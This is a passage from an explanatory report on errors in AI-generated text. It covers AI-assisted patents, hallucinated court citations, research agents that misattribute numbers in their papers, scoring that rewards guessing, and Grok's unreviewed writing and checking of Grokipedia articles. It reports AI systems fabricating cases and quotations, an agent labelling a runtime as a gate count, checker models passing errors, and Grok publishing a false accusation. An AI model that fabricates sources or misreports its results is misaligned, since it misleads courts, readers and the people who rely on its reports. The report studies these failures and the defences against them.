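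Donner, a patent lawyer, warns that even the milder 2021 notice could lead to more rejections and doesn't address how applicants might overcome them. In fact, the USPTO says applicants can submit the results of a real test, or offer arguments and evidence that the result would be as predicted.

A heading is lost when someone quotes a single sentence from the patent. It would still help, since a chemist who had seen it would probably write "predicted" in the article. The phrase "it is expected that" is better protection because it is part of the sentence people copy.

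### Inventions made with AI

A person can now ask a language model for a new compound and fifty prophetic examples to go with it. The USPTO's latest rules on who counts as the inventor in such cases date from 28 November 2025. The law firm Foley & Lardner explains that they withdrew earlier guidance that had in effect treated AI as an unnamed joint inventor, and that they apply the same standard to AI-assisted inventions as to any other. Barnes & Thornburg's *USPTO Director Revamps Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* traces the rule that only a human can be an inventor to a 2022 court decision, *Thaler v. Vidal*.

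The human must have conceived the invention, which roughly means forming a definite idea of the whole of it. Rich and Borella (2025) advise applicants to keep their prompts, the system's responses and a record of any changes they made to its designs, as evidence that a person was in control. Feng and colleagues' interaction cards for mathematics would preserve much the same information. It is still unsettled how much a person must contribute when an AI system does most of the analysis. According to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026), the guidance binds patent examiners but not the courts.

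Conceiving an invention doesn't require testing it. An applicant may therefore file examples that a model wrote, provided that a skilled person could follow the description and that it doesn't use the past tense for experiments nobody ran. A model trained on scientific papers could easily write "the mice were given", and an applicant who overlooked those words would be filing a false report. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expect opponents in court to argue that inventors who relied on AI didn't truly understand what they had conceived, or didn't describe it adequately.

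### Prior art that nobody has read

An untested example can also stop somebody else from getting a patent. Patents are only for what is new and not obvious, so examiners compare each application with what was already public, called the prior art. Botond Banfi and his co-inventors applied to patent iodide as a treatment for microbial diseases. Freilich recounts that the USPTO rejected the application because of a prophetic example in an earlier patent, in which an imaginary 45-year-old woman inhales iodide for asthma. The office's appeal board reasoned that the treatment, if used, would also have removed microbes from her throat.

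Companies already publish ideas to keep competitors from patenting them. With a language model, a company could publish a million variations on a rival's molecule, each with a use and a dose. The USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked the public what to do about machine-written disclosures on this scale, which might be published without any human contribution, supervision or review.

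Under the rules as the USPTO described them, a text can count against a later applicant even if nobody has tested what is in it:

- **Access.** A skilled person who searched with reasonable diligence must be able to find the text. Nobody has to have read it.
- **Novelty.** If the text describes the whole invention, the office presumes that it is enabling, meaning that a skilled person could make the invention work by following it. The applicant has to prove otherwise. The presumption is the same whether the writer was a person or a machine.
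- **Obviousness.** A text can count for what it teaches even if the device it describes doesn't work.

Generating a recipe takes seconds, but an applicant who wants to show that it fails may have to run the experiment that its publisher never ran. IPWatchdog reports that since October 2025 the USPTO has been piloting a service that sends applicants AI-generated search results before examination. As a result, an applicant could be the first person to read the machine-written disclosure that blocks their patent.

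The USPTO asked whether it should treat such texts differently, how the possibility of hallucinations should affect them, and whether people who submit a text they know to be AI-generated should have to say so. It took no position in the consultation, which did not change any rules.

A label reading "AI-generated" would give an examiner a reason for caution, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had tried the recipe. The asthma example was untested even though a human wrote it. Freilich proposes that the law stop presuming that prophetic examples work and instead require patent owners to show that they do. Under the same principle, an examiner who relied on an untested text as prior art would have to explain why what it describes would work, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

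## References that do not exist and numbers with the wrong source

Patent drafters must at least describe untested examples in a verb tense that warns careful readers, but a reference made up by a language model looks like any other until someone tries to find the source. Other errors are harder to notice because the source exists.

### Three kinds of failure

In 2023 two New York lawyers suing an airline filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists ten of the invented decisions in his database *AI Hallucination Cases*. The judge sanctioned both lawyers and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

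A real source may also not contain what a writer cites it for. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge found seven quotations in a lawyer's motion that did not appear in the rulings it cited or misrepresented them. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk had caught other false quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reading it.

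In the third kind of failure, a number is real but is presented as a measure of the wrong thing. An AI research agent wrote in a paper that a method increased the number of CNOT gates, which are basic operations in quantum computing, by a factor of 1.57. In the agent's files, 1.57 was the time in seconds that one step of a program took.

A reader can expose an invented decision by searching for the case name, but has to open a real ruling to find that a quotation is missing from it. The 1.57 would pass both checks, since the file exists and contains the number. To catch the error, a reader has to check which measurement produced the number.

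The invented decisions and quotations are fabricated in the sense used here. The 1.57 is better described as misattributed, since it was not made up, but it supports the claim about the gates no more than an invented number would.

An AI system can also introduce errors after a person has done the research properly. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* describes a Maryland firm whose lawyers found their cases in an established legal database, then used an AI system to edit the briefs. The system corrupted quotations from those cases.

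### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person's name reveals the person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which can't tell valid statements from invalid ones will also generate invalid ones:

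```
rate of false output  ≳  2 × rate of misjudging whether a statement is valid
```

For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about (≳) the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The bound is approximate because the full theorem subtracts two terms that are usually small, one of which measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies.

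This result does not fit references very well, because authors advertise their papers and so a title usually appears in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, gives another explanation for made-up references, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Charlotin told AFP, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that legal citations are easy to imitate because they always have the same format. The protein model that wrote PubMed numbers had likewise learned their format without learning the facts behind them.

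The second part concerns what happens after pretraining. Developers then train a model to be more accurate and compare it with others on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. The guess then earns, on average:

```
p − (1 − p) × L
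```

"I don't know" earns 0, so guessing pays whenever *p* is greater than L / (1 + L).

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Guessing pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The 2025 version of their paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% confidence threshold, but its own formula gives 3, which the 2026 version uses.

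They propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust. They tested the idea with a simple remedy on four models from 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, without → with the remedy | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without → with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
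| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Every model made fewer errors with the remedy, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

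The experiment shows that ordinary scoring discourages a useful fix, but not how much of the made-up material in court filings is due to scoring. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

### From Galactica to 2,184 court decisions

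In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Meta put online a demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works and meant to help researchers. Users soon got it to write fluent articles on nonsensical subjects and attribute invented papers to real scientists. Meta withdrew the demo after three days.

Courts have since produced the best-known count. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that Charlotin's database held 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The legal software company Vaquill reported that it held 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Hicks notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves.

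On 31 March 2026 alone, 17 American court decisions mentioned suspected AI hallucinations. The true number of cases is higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that lawyers and judges miss many hallucinations, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most trial court decisions are not in the databases that Charlotin and others can search.

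When Charlotin's database held around 1,800 cases, Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) counted about 1,500 instances of fabricated case law, 750 of misrepresented case law and 500 of false quotations. The categories overlap. In one British immigration case, the database records one fabricated decision and four misrepresented ones. Misrepresentation is probably undercounted, since a judge has to read the cited ruling to notice it.

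In research papers, made-up references are still rare but increasingly common:

- **Machine learning.** At least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025, about 1%, contained fabricated citations, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).
- **Language technology.** Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with nonexistent references at three conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them came from the most recent one.
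- **Computing education.** *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 made-up references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.
- **Biomedicine.** *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that searched about 2.5 million papers. In 2023 one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference, and in early 2026 one in 277 did.

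*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* also describes a study of four other collections, which estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in them in 2025. The *Lancet* study identified 4,046 in just over three years. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first is an estimate, the second is a count of confirmed cases, and they cover different papers.

Better tools reduce invented references more than they reduce misused sources. Tay, a librarian in Singapore, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that these tools almost never invent one, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to check each citation. They still cite real papers for claims the papers don't support. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve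 documents before answering. That study counted wrong answers and misused sources as hallucinations, as well as invented sources.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Research agents run experiments and write papers about them, so they produce numbers as well as references. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined where those numbers came from, using the public files of a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on fifteen open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the benchmark's integrity check, and commentators tended to describe the failures as fabrication.

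The submissions failed 52% of the language model judge's checks on whether a paper matched its code and 38% of its checks on whether the numbers were traceable, but only 1% of its checks for results typed directly into the code. One paper, for instance, claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand:

| Label | Numbers |
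|---|---|
| Traceable: the files give this value for this quantity | 158 |
| Wrong source: the value belongs to a different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a result, for example a chosen setting | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 were real numbers that the papers mislabelled. The share is about 81% when weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers. One paper credited a new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the competing older method. Others reported the result of a single run as an average, or a standard deviation as an error. Even the six missing numbers may not be fabricated, because an agent could have calculated a value without saving it.

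The table's proportions can't be used as error rates, because the researchers deliberately included extra numbers that their checking program had accepted. Their weighted results imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the reported numbers lacked support.

The obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for the number. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results, since most of those numbers do appear somewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues propose a stricter checker:

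1. It extracts each decimal or percentage from the paper, together with the words around it.
2. It finds entries in the result files that round to the same value, ignoring bulk data.
3. It scores each entry by how many words its label shares with the words around the claim.
4. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
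5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and beats every decoy's score.

The score is:

```
shared words / (√(distinct words in both) × √(words around the claim))
```

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The checker found an entry with almost that name and the value 0.87487, scored the match 0.38, and certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

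Of the 85 numbers the checker certified in the labelled sample, 78 (92%) were traceable. However, it certifies only about 23% of results. In a fresh set of submissions, an estimated 57% of the results it left uncertified were traceable, so a lack of certification doesn't show that a result is false. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7 of those 53. When the two agreed on a number from outside the tuning data, they were right 51 times out of 52.

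On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. These results come from one benchmark, and both people who labelled the numbers were on the research team. A certified number can still come from a badly designed experiment.

Rewards for guessing explain these errors less well than they explain invented cases, because the right number was often in the agent's files, so it had no need to guess. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values into a paper directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them. That would prevent most of the errors they found, but not a false quotation from a court ruling.

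### Rules for lawyers and researchers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026. From 1 January 2027, it prohibits any paper filed in a California court from containing a citation that a lawyer responsible for the filing "has not personally verified". Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) explains that the rule appears to cover every citation, whether or not AI supplied it. Law firms normally share responsibility for violations by their lawyers. Lawyers must also tell the court when they have used generative AI in a document, but the law doesn't specify how much use triggers this duty.

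This comes close to human review as defined here, since an accountable person has to examine each citation. How closely the person must look is unclear. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) describes an earlier version that required "the" responsible attorney to "personally read and verify" citations. The final text requires only that "an" attorney verify them. A lawyer might argue that it is enough to look up the case, which would catch an invented decision but not a false quotation. Courts have not settled the point. Another state's court rule, quoted by UNC Law Library, more clearly requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

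In May 2026 arXiv, the main server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. The ban requires "incontrovertible" evidence that they did not check it, such as a hallucinated reference or a chatbot's leftover comment to the user. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv, quoted by Research Information, said that if authors did not check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

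The rule as announced required a peer-reviewed venue to accept an author's later papers before arXiv would take them. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). He said that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement and that arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically for three submissions. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. The ban also can't do much about misattributed numbers, because they rarely leave incontrovertible evidence in the paper itself.

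Conferences mostly rely on authors to take responsibility for their papers. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for the output. Organisers could reject a paper without review if it broke these rules. NeurIPS also held authors responsible for their whole papers in 2025, but it still accepted at least 53 papers with fabricated citations.

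### Hallucination, bullshit or confabulation

People disagree about what to call a made-up reference. "Hallucination" suggests faulty perception, but a model that answers from its trained parameters isn't perceiving anything. "Fabrication" suggests a person who means to deceive. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use it in roughly that sense when they call fabrication a question of intent and misattribution a question of record-keeping.

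In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer the term "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without concern for the truth. A liar, by contrast, cares about the truth enough to hide it. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and that whether it also produces the hard kind depends on whether it can have intentions.

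This account has the advantage of covering true output as well as false. But complete indifference to truth is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, in which models declined to answer more often when the stated penalty was higher. Their output therefore depended, at least a little, on how likely an answer was to be right. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that a model trained to earn points still has no concern for truth itself. Either way, the account fits the 1.57 poorly, because that number looks more like a copying error.

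"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with false stories without meaning to deceive anyone. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge, and that are therefore arbitrary or change when someone repeats the question. The three different birthdays a model gave for Kalai are an example. This definition makes the term testable, but it leaves out a model that gives the same false date every time.

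When labelling a claim, it is more practical to use "fabricated" without implying intent. The judge in the airline case needed to know that the decisions did not exist, whatever had happened inside ChatGPT. Intent becomes relevant when someone has to decide on a punishment, and courts and arXiv punish humans rather than AI systems.

### Who answers for the claim

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that current language models don't make assertions. On their view, an entity that makes assertions must meet two conditions. First, its output must have the function of describing the world. Second, the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with rules. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first condition, and one trained further for correctness may meet it but still fails the second.

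Developers already penalise models for errors, and Kalai and colleagues want them to do so more often, but these penalties adjust a score during testing or training. A reader who has received a false citation can't hold the model to account as a judge can fine a lawyer, so the penalties don't meet the second condition as Butlin and Viebahn state it.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, sees a similar difficulty with testimony, which philosophers usually define as requiring an intention to communicate. Bell presumes that present AI systems lack such intentions. He proposes keeping the definition but treating an AI system as if it were a human witness when that helps with a question such as how far to rely on it. A reader can then ask about a model's track record without supposing that the model vouches for its claims.

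Butlin and Viebahn consider "proxy assertions", which AI systems can generate on behalf of people. If a lawyer signs a brief that Claude wrote, the lawyer makes the claims in it. A Louisiana judge applied the same principle when he fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course about using AI. The lawyer had believed that Claude's output was accurate, but the judge held that ignorance of the risks was no longer an excuse.

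Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible for a paper, provided that each of them consented to it. People have sometimes added the name of a large scientific collaboration to a paper without telling the collaboration. If one member of a collaboration posts a paper without clearance, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to identify and discipline that person. arXiv may also suspend that person, but not the thousands of others on the author list.

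## Grokipedia: an encyclopedia written and checked by a model

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers too liberal. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and decides which corrections to accept, so the articles have no human authors whom a court or a preprint server could hold responsible. Many articles carry the notice "Fact-checked by Grok".

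### How Grok produces an article

xAI has not published its method. Musk said that programmers told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete", according to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. The site opened with about 885,000 articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of them and found that 56% had a footer crediting Wikipedia. Those articles also had a public log of the changes Grok had made.

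The rest had neither, though Grok had copied some of them too. The article on an Indian power station copied Wikipedia's opening word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". In this report's terms that text is retrieved, but without the footer a reader would take it for Grok's own work.

DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that the site had more than six million articles by August 2026. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) describes the newer versions as less directly dependent on Wikipedia's text.

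The fact-check notice names Grok as the checker but doesn't show which claims Grok examined, which sources it used or what it corrected. The notice doesn't mean that a person has reviewed the article, since no one is required to.

### Asking Grok for a correction

Readers can't edit articles directly. They propose changes through a form, and Grok approves or rejects each one. In the first few months, a typical decision took about three minutes.

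Grok also sends suggested edits to itself. By February 2026 these made up more than three quarters of all suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own. These rates don't show whether its decisions were right. On 31 January Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, although the batch released a day earlier mentioned him several times.

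DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people had submitted 42.6% of all human requests. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found only a weak resemblance between the contributors to the same pages on the two sites (a correlation of 0.18), but it covered just a short period after Grokipedia introduced suggestions.

*Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes how hard it can be to remove a false claim from Grokipedia. The entry on Charlie Savage, a *New York Times* reporter, stated that a *National Review* writer had published an article on 4 August 2020 accusing him of quoting selectively from a lawyer's plea agreement in an article of 30 July. Neither article existed. When a volunteer pointed Grok to Savage's blog post about the errors, Grok refused to act because the post came from the subject of the entry and had no independent confirmation.

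Such a policy is reasonable for most disputes, but nobody publishes articles confirming that an imaginary event didn't happen. The volunteer tried again with a government press release showing that the plea agreement dated from 19 August, after both supposed articles. This time Grok accepted the blog post as reliable and deleted the passage. Grok had published the accusation without evidence, and Savage was able to get rid of it only because the dates happened to conflict.

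### Five months without a decision

Grok stopped deciding on suggestions on 24 April 2026, and xAI did not announce the change. DiResta and Robertson checked 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggestions in total and found no decisions from the three months before their report; 13,002 suggestions were still awaiting a decision. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date, and the text was the same in every pair.

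The log of earlier decisions had also become unreliable as a record of provenance. A mass rewrite on 14 March apparently broke the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to, and the log then showed many accepted suggestions as rejected. Nine of the ten launch-week changes to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejections, even though the article seems to contain them.

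Updates resumed in late September, and version 0.3 followed on 30 September. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* reported that Grok had last checked Barack Obama's entry two days earlier and the sources for Honolulu about seven months earlier. These dates are an improvement on an undated notice because they let readers see that the Honolulu check is old. In November, Adair still found many articles out of date.

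### Copied text and weaker sources

Triedman and Mantzarlis measured copying by splitting the articles into short chunks and using a program to score how similar each chunk was in meaning to its Wikipedia counterpart, with 1 being a perfect match. Articles that credited Wikipedia averaged 0.90 and the others averaged 0.77. Articles on controversial subjects averaged 0.73.

They also compared the sources, using a list on which Wikipedia's editors rate 880 websites:

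| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. A second set of ratings, not made by Wikipedia's editors, gave similar results. Still, most of the citations on both sites are to websites that neither set of ratings covers. Grokipedia also has nearly twice as many citations as Wikipedia, so any one article has more chances to include a bad one.

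A bad source makes an error more likely but doesn't prove one. These figures are therefore evidence of how well Grokipedia's claims are supported, and only indirectly of whether they are true. They also describe the first version of the site, which Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) found to be much wordier than version 0.2 in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*.

### How accurate the articles are

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, came closest to measuring accuracy. They selected 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles that had counterparts on Grokipedia, and used their own system, LLMpedia, to write about the same subjects from a model's memory alone. A second language model extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them with the corresponding Wikipedia article.

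| | Supported | Contradicted | Wikipedia doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| LLMpedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.2% |

The test mostly measures agreement with Wikipedia, so more than 1.8% of Grokipedia's claims could be false. If Grok invents an award that Wikipedia doesn't mention, the claim goes in the last column, along with any true detail that Grok found elsewhere. If Grok copies an error from Wikipedia, the claim counts as supported. Grokipedia is supposed to add material, so we should expect it to agree less often.

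PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, found that where Grokipedia's wording differed from Wikipedia's, the new text lacked references, had citations that didn't support it, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims. Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist was a copy of Wikipedia's with one added line, which said that her father had died in May 2021 and cited an article from 2017.

Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him. He considered seven of them inventions, including an award from Manhattan College. A second article merges him with a baseball coach of the same name. Both articles had the label "fact-checked by Grok".

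Adair's count covers only his own biography, so it can't establish an error rate for the site. But because he knows his own life, he could identify made-up claims that a comparison with Wikipedia would have left unresolved.

### How far the articles lean

An article can be slanted without containing an error. In 2019 Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. Wikipedia reports the signing in neutral terms, while Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Koch and Posztos (2026) use this pair in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* to introduce their method, in which a program estimates the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability.

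| February 2026 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies compared | 572 | 590 |
| Share that lean further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia | 89% | 53% |
| Average shift to the right | 0.126 | 0.001 |

The same politicians had almost identical averages in November, after the March rewrite. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers could also compare the shift with a score based on each person's votes, which is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives:

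```
shift to the right ≈ 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score
```

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia makes liberals' biographies more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, rather than favouring one party. They suggest that the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. The second number in the formula supports this. The first number deserves more attention than they give it, because the biography of a politician exactly in the middle would still shift right by 0.067, about half the average shift for Republicans. Only biographies of politicians scoring below about −0.30 shift left.

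A comparison of Republican candidates showed no clear sign that Grokipedia helps those backed by Musk's political action committee. Candidates in races where the committee had spent money shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for those in similarly contested races without its spending. The groups had only 27 and 31 people, so the comparison could have missed a small effect.

Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the program can't distinguish taking a side from describing a position. Conservatives' biographies lean right on Wikipedia too, presumably because they describe conservative views. All these results also use Wikipedia as the baseline. Vlahos and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects in left-leaning terms and Grokipedia was modestly further right. Someone who thinks Wikipedia leans left could accept all these numbers and regard part of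 the shift as a correction. That argument doesn't apply to Adair's award or Savage's missing articles, which are false regardless of Wikipedia's slant.

### Wikipedia's rules on text from language models

Wikipedia's volunteers, by contrast, adopted a policy in August 2025 that lets administrators of the English edition delete a page immediately, without the usual discussion, if it shows signs that a language model wrote it and no person reviewed it. The signs are remarks addressed to a chatbot's user (such as "Here is your Wikipedia article"), references that don't exist, and nonsensical citations.

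An administrator can apply this rule without deciding whether the page is true. Any reasonable reviewer would have removed these traces, so their presence shows that nobody accountable read the page before posting it. The rule works only against careless people, since a page without these traces may also be unchecked.

Editors later added broader rules. In November 2025 they adopted a guideline against using language models to create new articles from scratch. In March 2026 the guideline became a ban on using them to generate or rewrite article text, with exceptions for translation and for light copy-editing of one's own writing.

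The ban has a drawback. Wikipedia's article on Adair has no errors in 700 words, but he complains that it dwells on trivial events and lacks criticism of his work. He thinks AI is good at finding details in obscure corners of the internet, and that overworked editors could use the help. The rules allow this if a person checks the details and writes the text. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia*, sees a different threat to Wikipedia from AI tools that use its content and draw away its readers.

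### Can a model label its own claims?

A label showing how sure the model is of each claim would be more informative than "fact-checked". It would be useful only if the model were calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the claims it marks as 90% sure are right.

If a model labels 100 claims as 90% certain and 75 of them are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and a reader who expected 10 errors gets 25. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a model that really was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would nearly always get between 84 and 96 claims right.

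Calibration is not enough to find the errors, though. Here are three ways to label the same 100 claims:

| Label | Claims that are right | Calibrated? | Helps to find the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 marked 90% | 75 | No | No |
| All 100 marked 75% | 75 | Yes | No |
| 60 marked 95%, 40 marked 45% | 57 of the 60, 18 of the 40 | Yes | Yes |

A notice that appears on both good and bad articles has the same weakness as the first two rows. Adair's two articles had the same notice, even though one was about a man who doesn't exist.

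Models have often stated too much confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions released in 2025, requires models to give a confidence level with every answer. The leading models of that time answered most questions wrong and usually reported high confidence anyway. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, somewhat newer models also guessed too often when wrong answers carried a penalty.

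Stated confidence has some value, however. In one of Saeed and Razniewski's tests, GPT-5 mini first wrote a fact sheet about the subject, limited to facts to which it assigned at least 75% confidence. The share of supported claims in its articles rose from 89.5% to 93.0%. Some of the gain may have come from writing notes first, regardless of the confidence threshold.

These results suggest that a model can usefully sort its own claims, but that somebody else has to measure how accurate its stated confidence is. A label such as "90% sure" would be much more informative if it also showed how often the model's earlier claims at that level turned out to be right.

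### Why a second model may miss the same mistakes

Developers often use one model to check another, with mixed results, as DeepMind found when its verifier passed many flawed answers to Erdős problems.

Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 of their checking model's verdicts, 33 each of "supported", "contradicted" and "unresolved". The reviewer found 37 claims supported, 24 contradicted and 38 unresolved, and so disagreed with at least nine of the model's 33 "contradicted" verdicts. The overall share of supported claims hardly changed, but the model's "contradicted" verdicts were clearly less dependable than its "supported" ones. This matters for the comparison with Grokipedia, where the difference in false claims was only one percentage point.

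A check is most valuable when the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's. Suppose a model writes 100 claims, 20 of them false, and a checker misses a fifth of false claims in general. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, about 4 false claims remain after the check. If the checker misses 60% of this writer's false claims, 12 remain. The article has the same notice in both cases.

Shared training produces the second situation. Developers draw on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common on the web can enter many models at once. Some also train new models on the output of older ones. If the writer and the checker have both learned, wrongly, that a protein is inactive, the checker won't correct the error. The models in the protein study agreed with doubtful entries in UniProt.

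In 2025 Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked their wrong answers at random on a four-choice question, they would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so switching to another company's model does not fully solve the problem.

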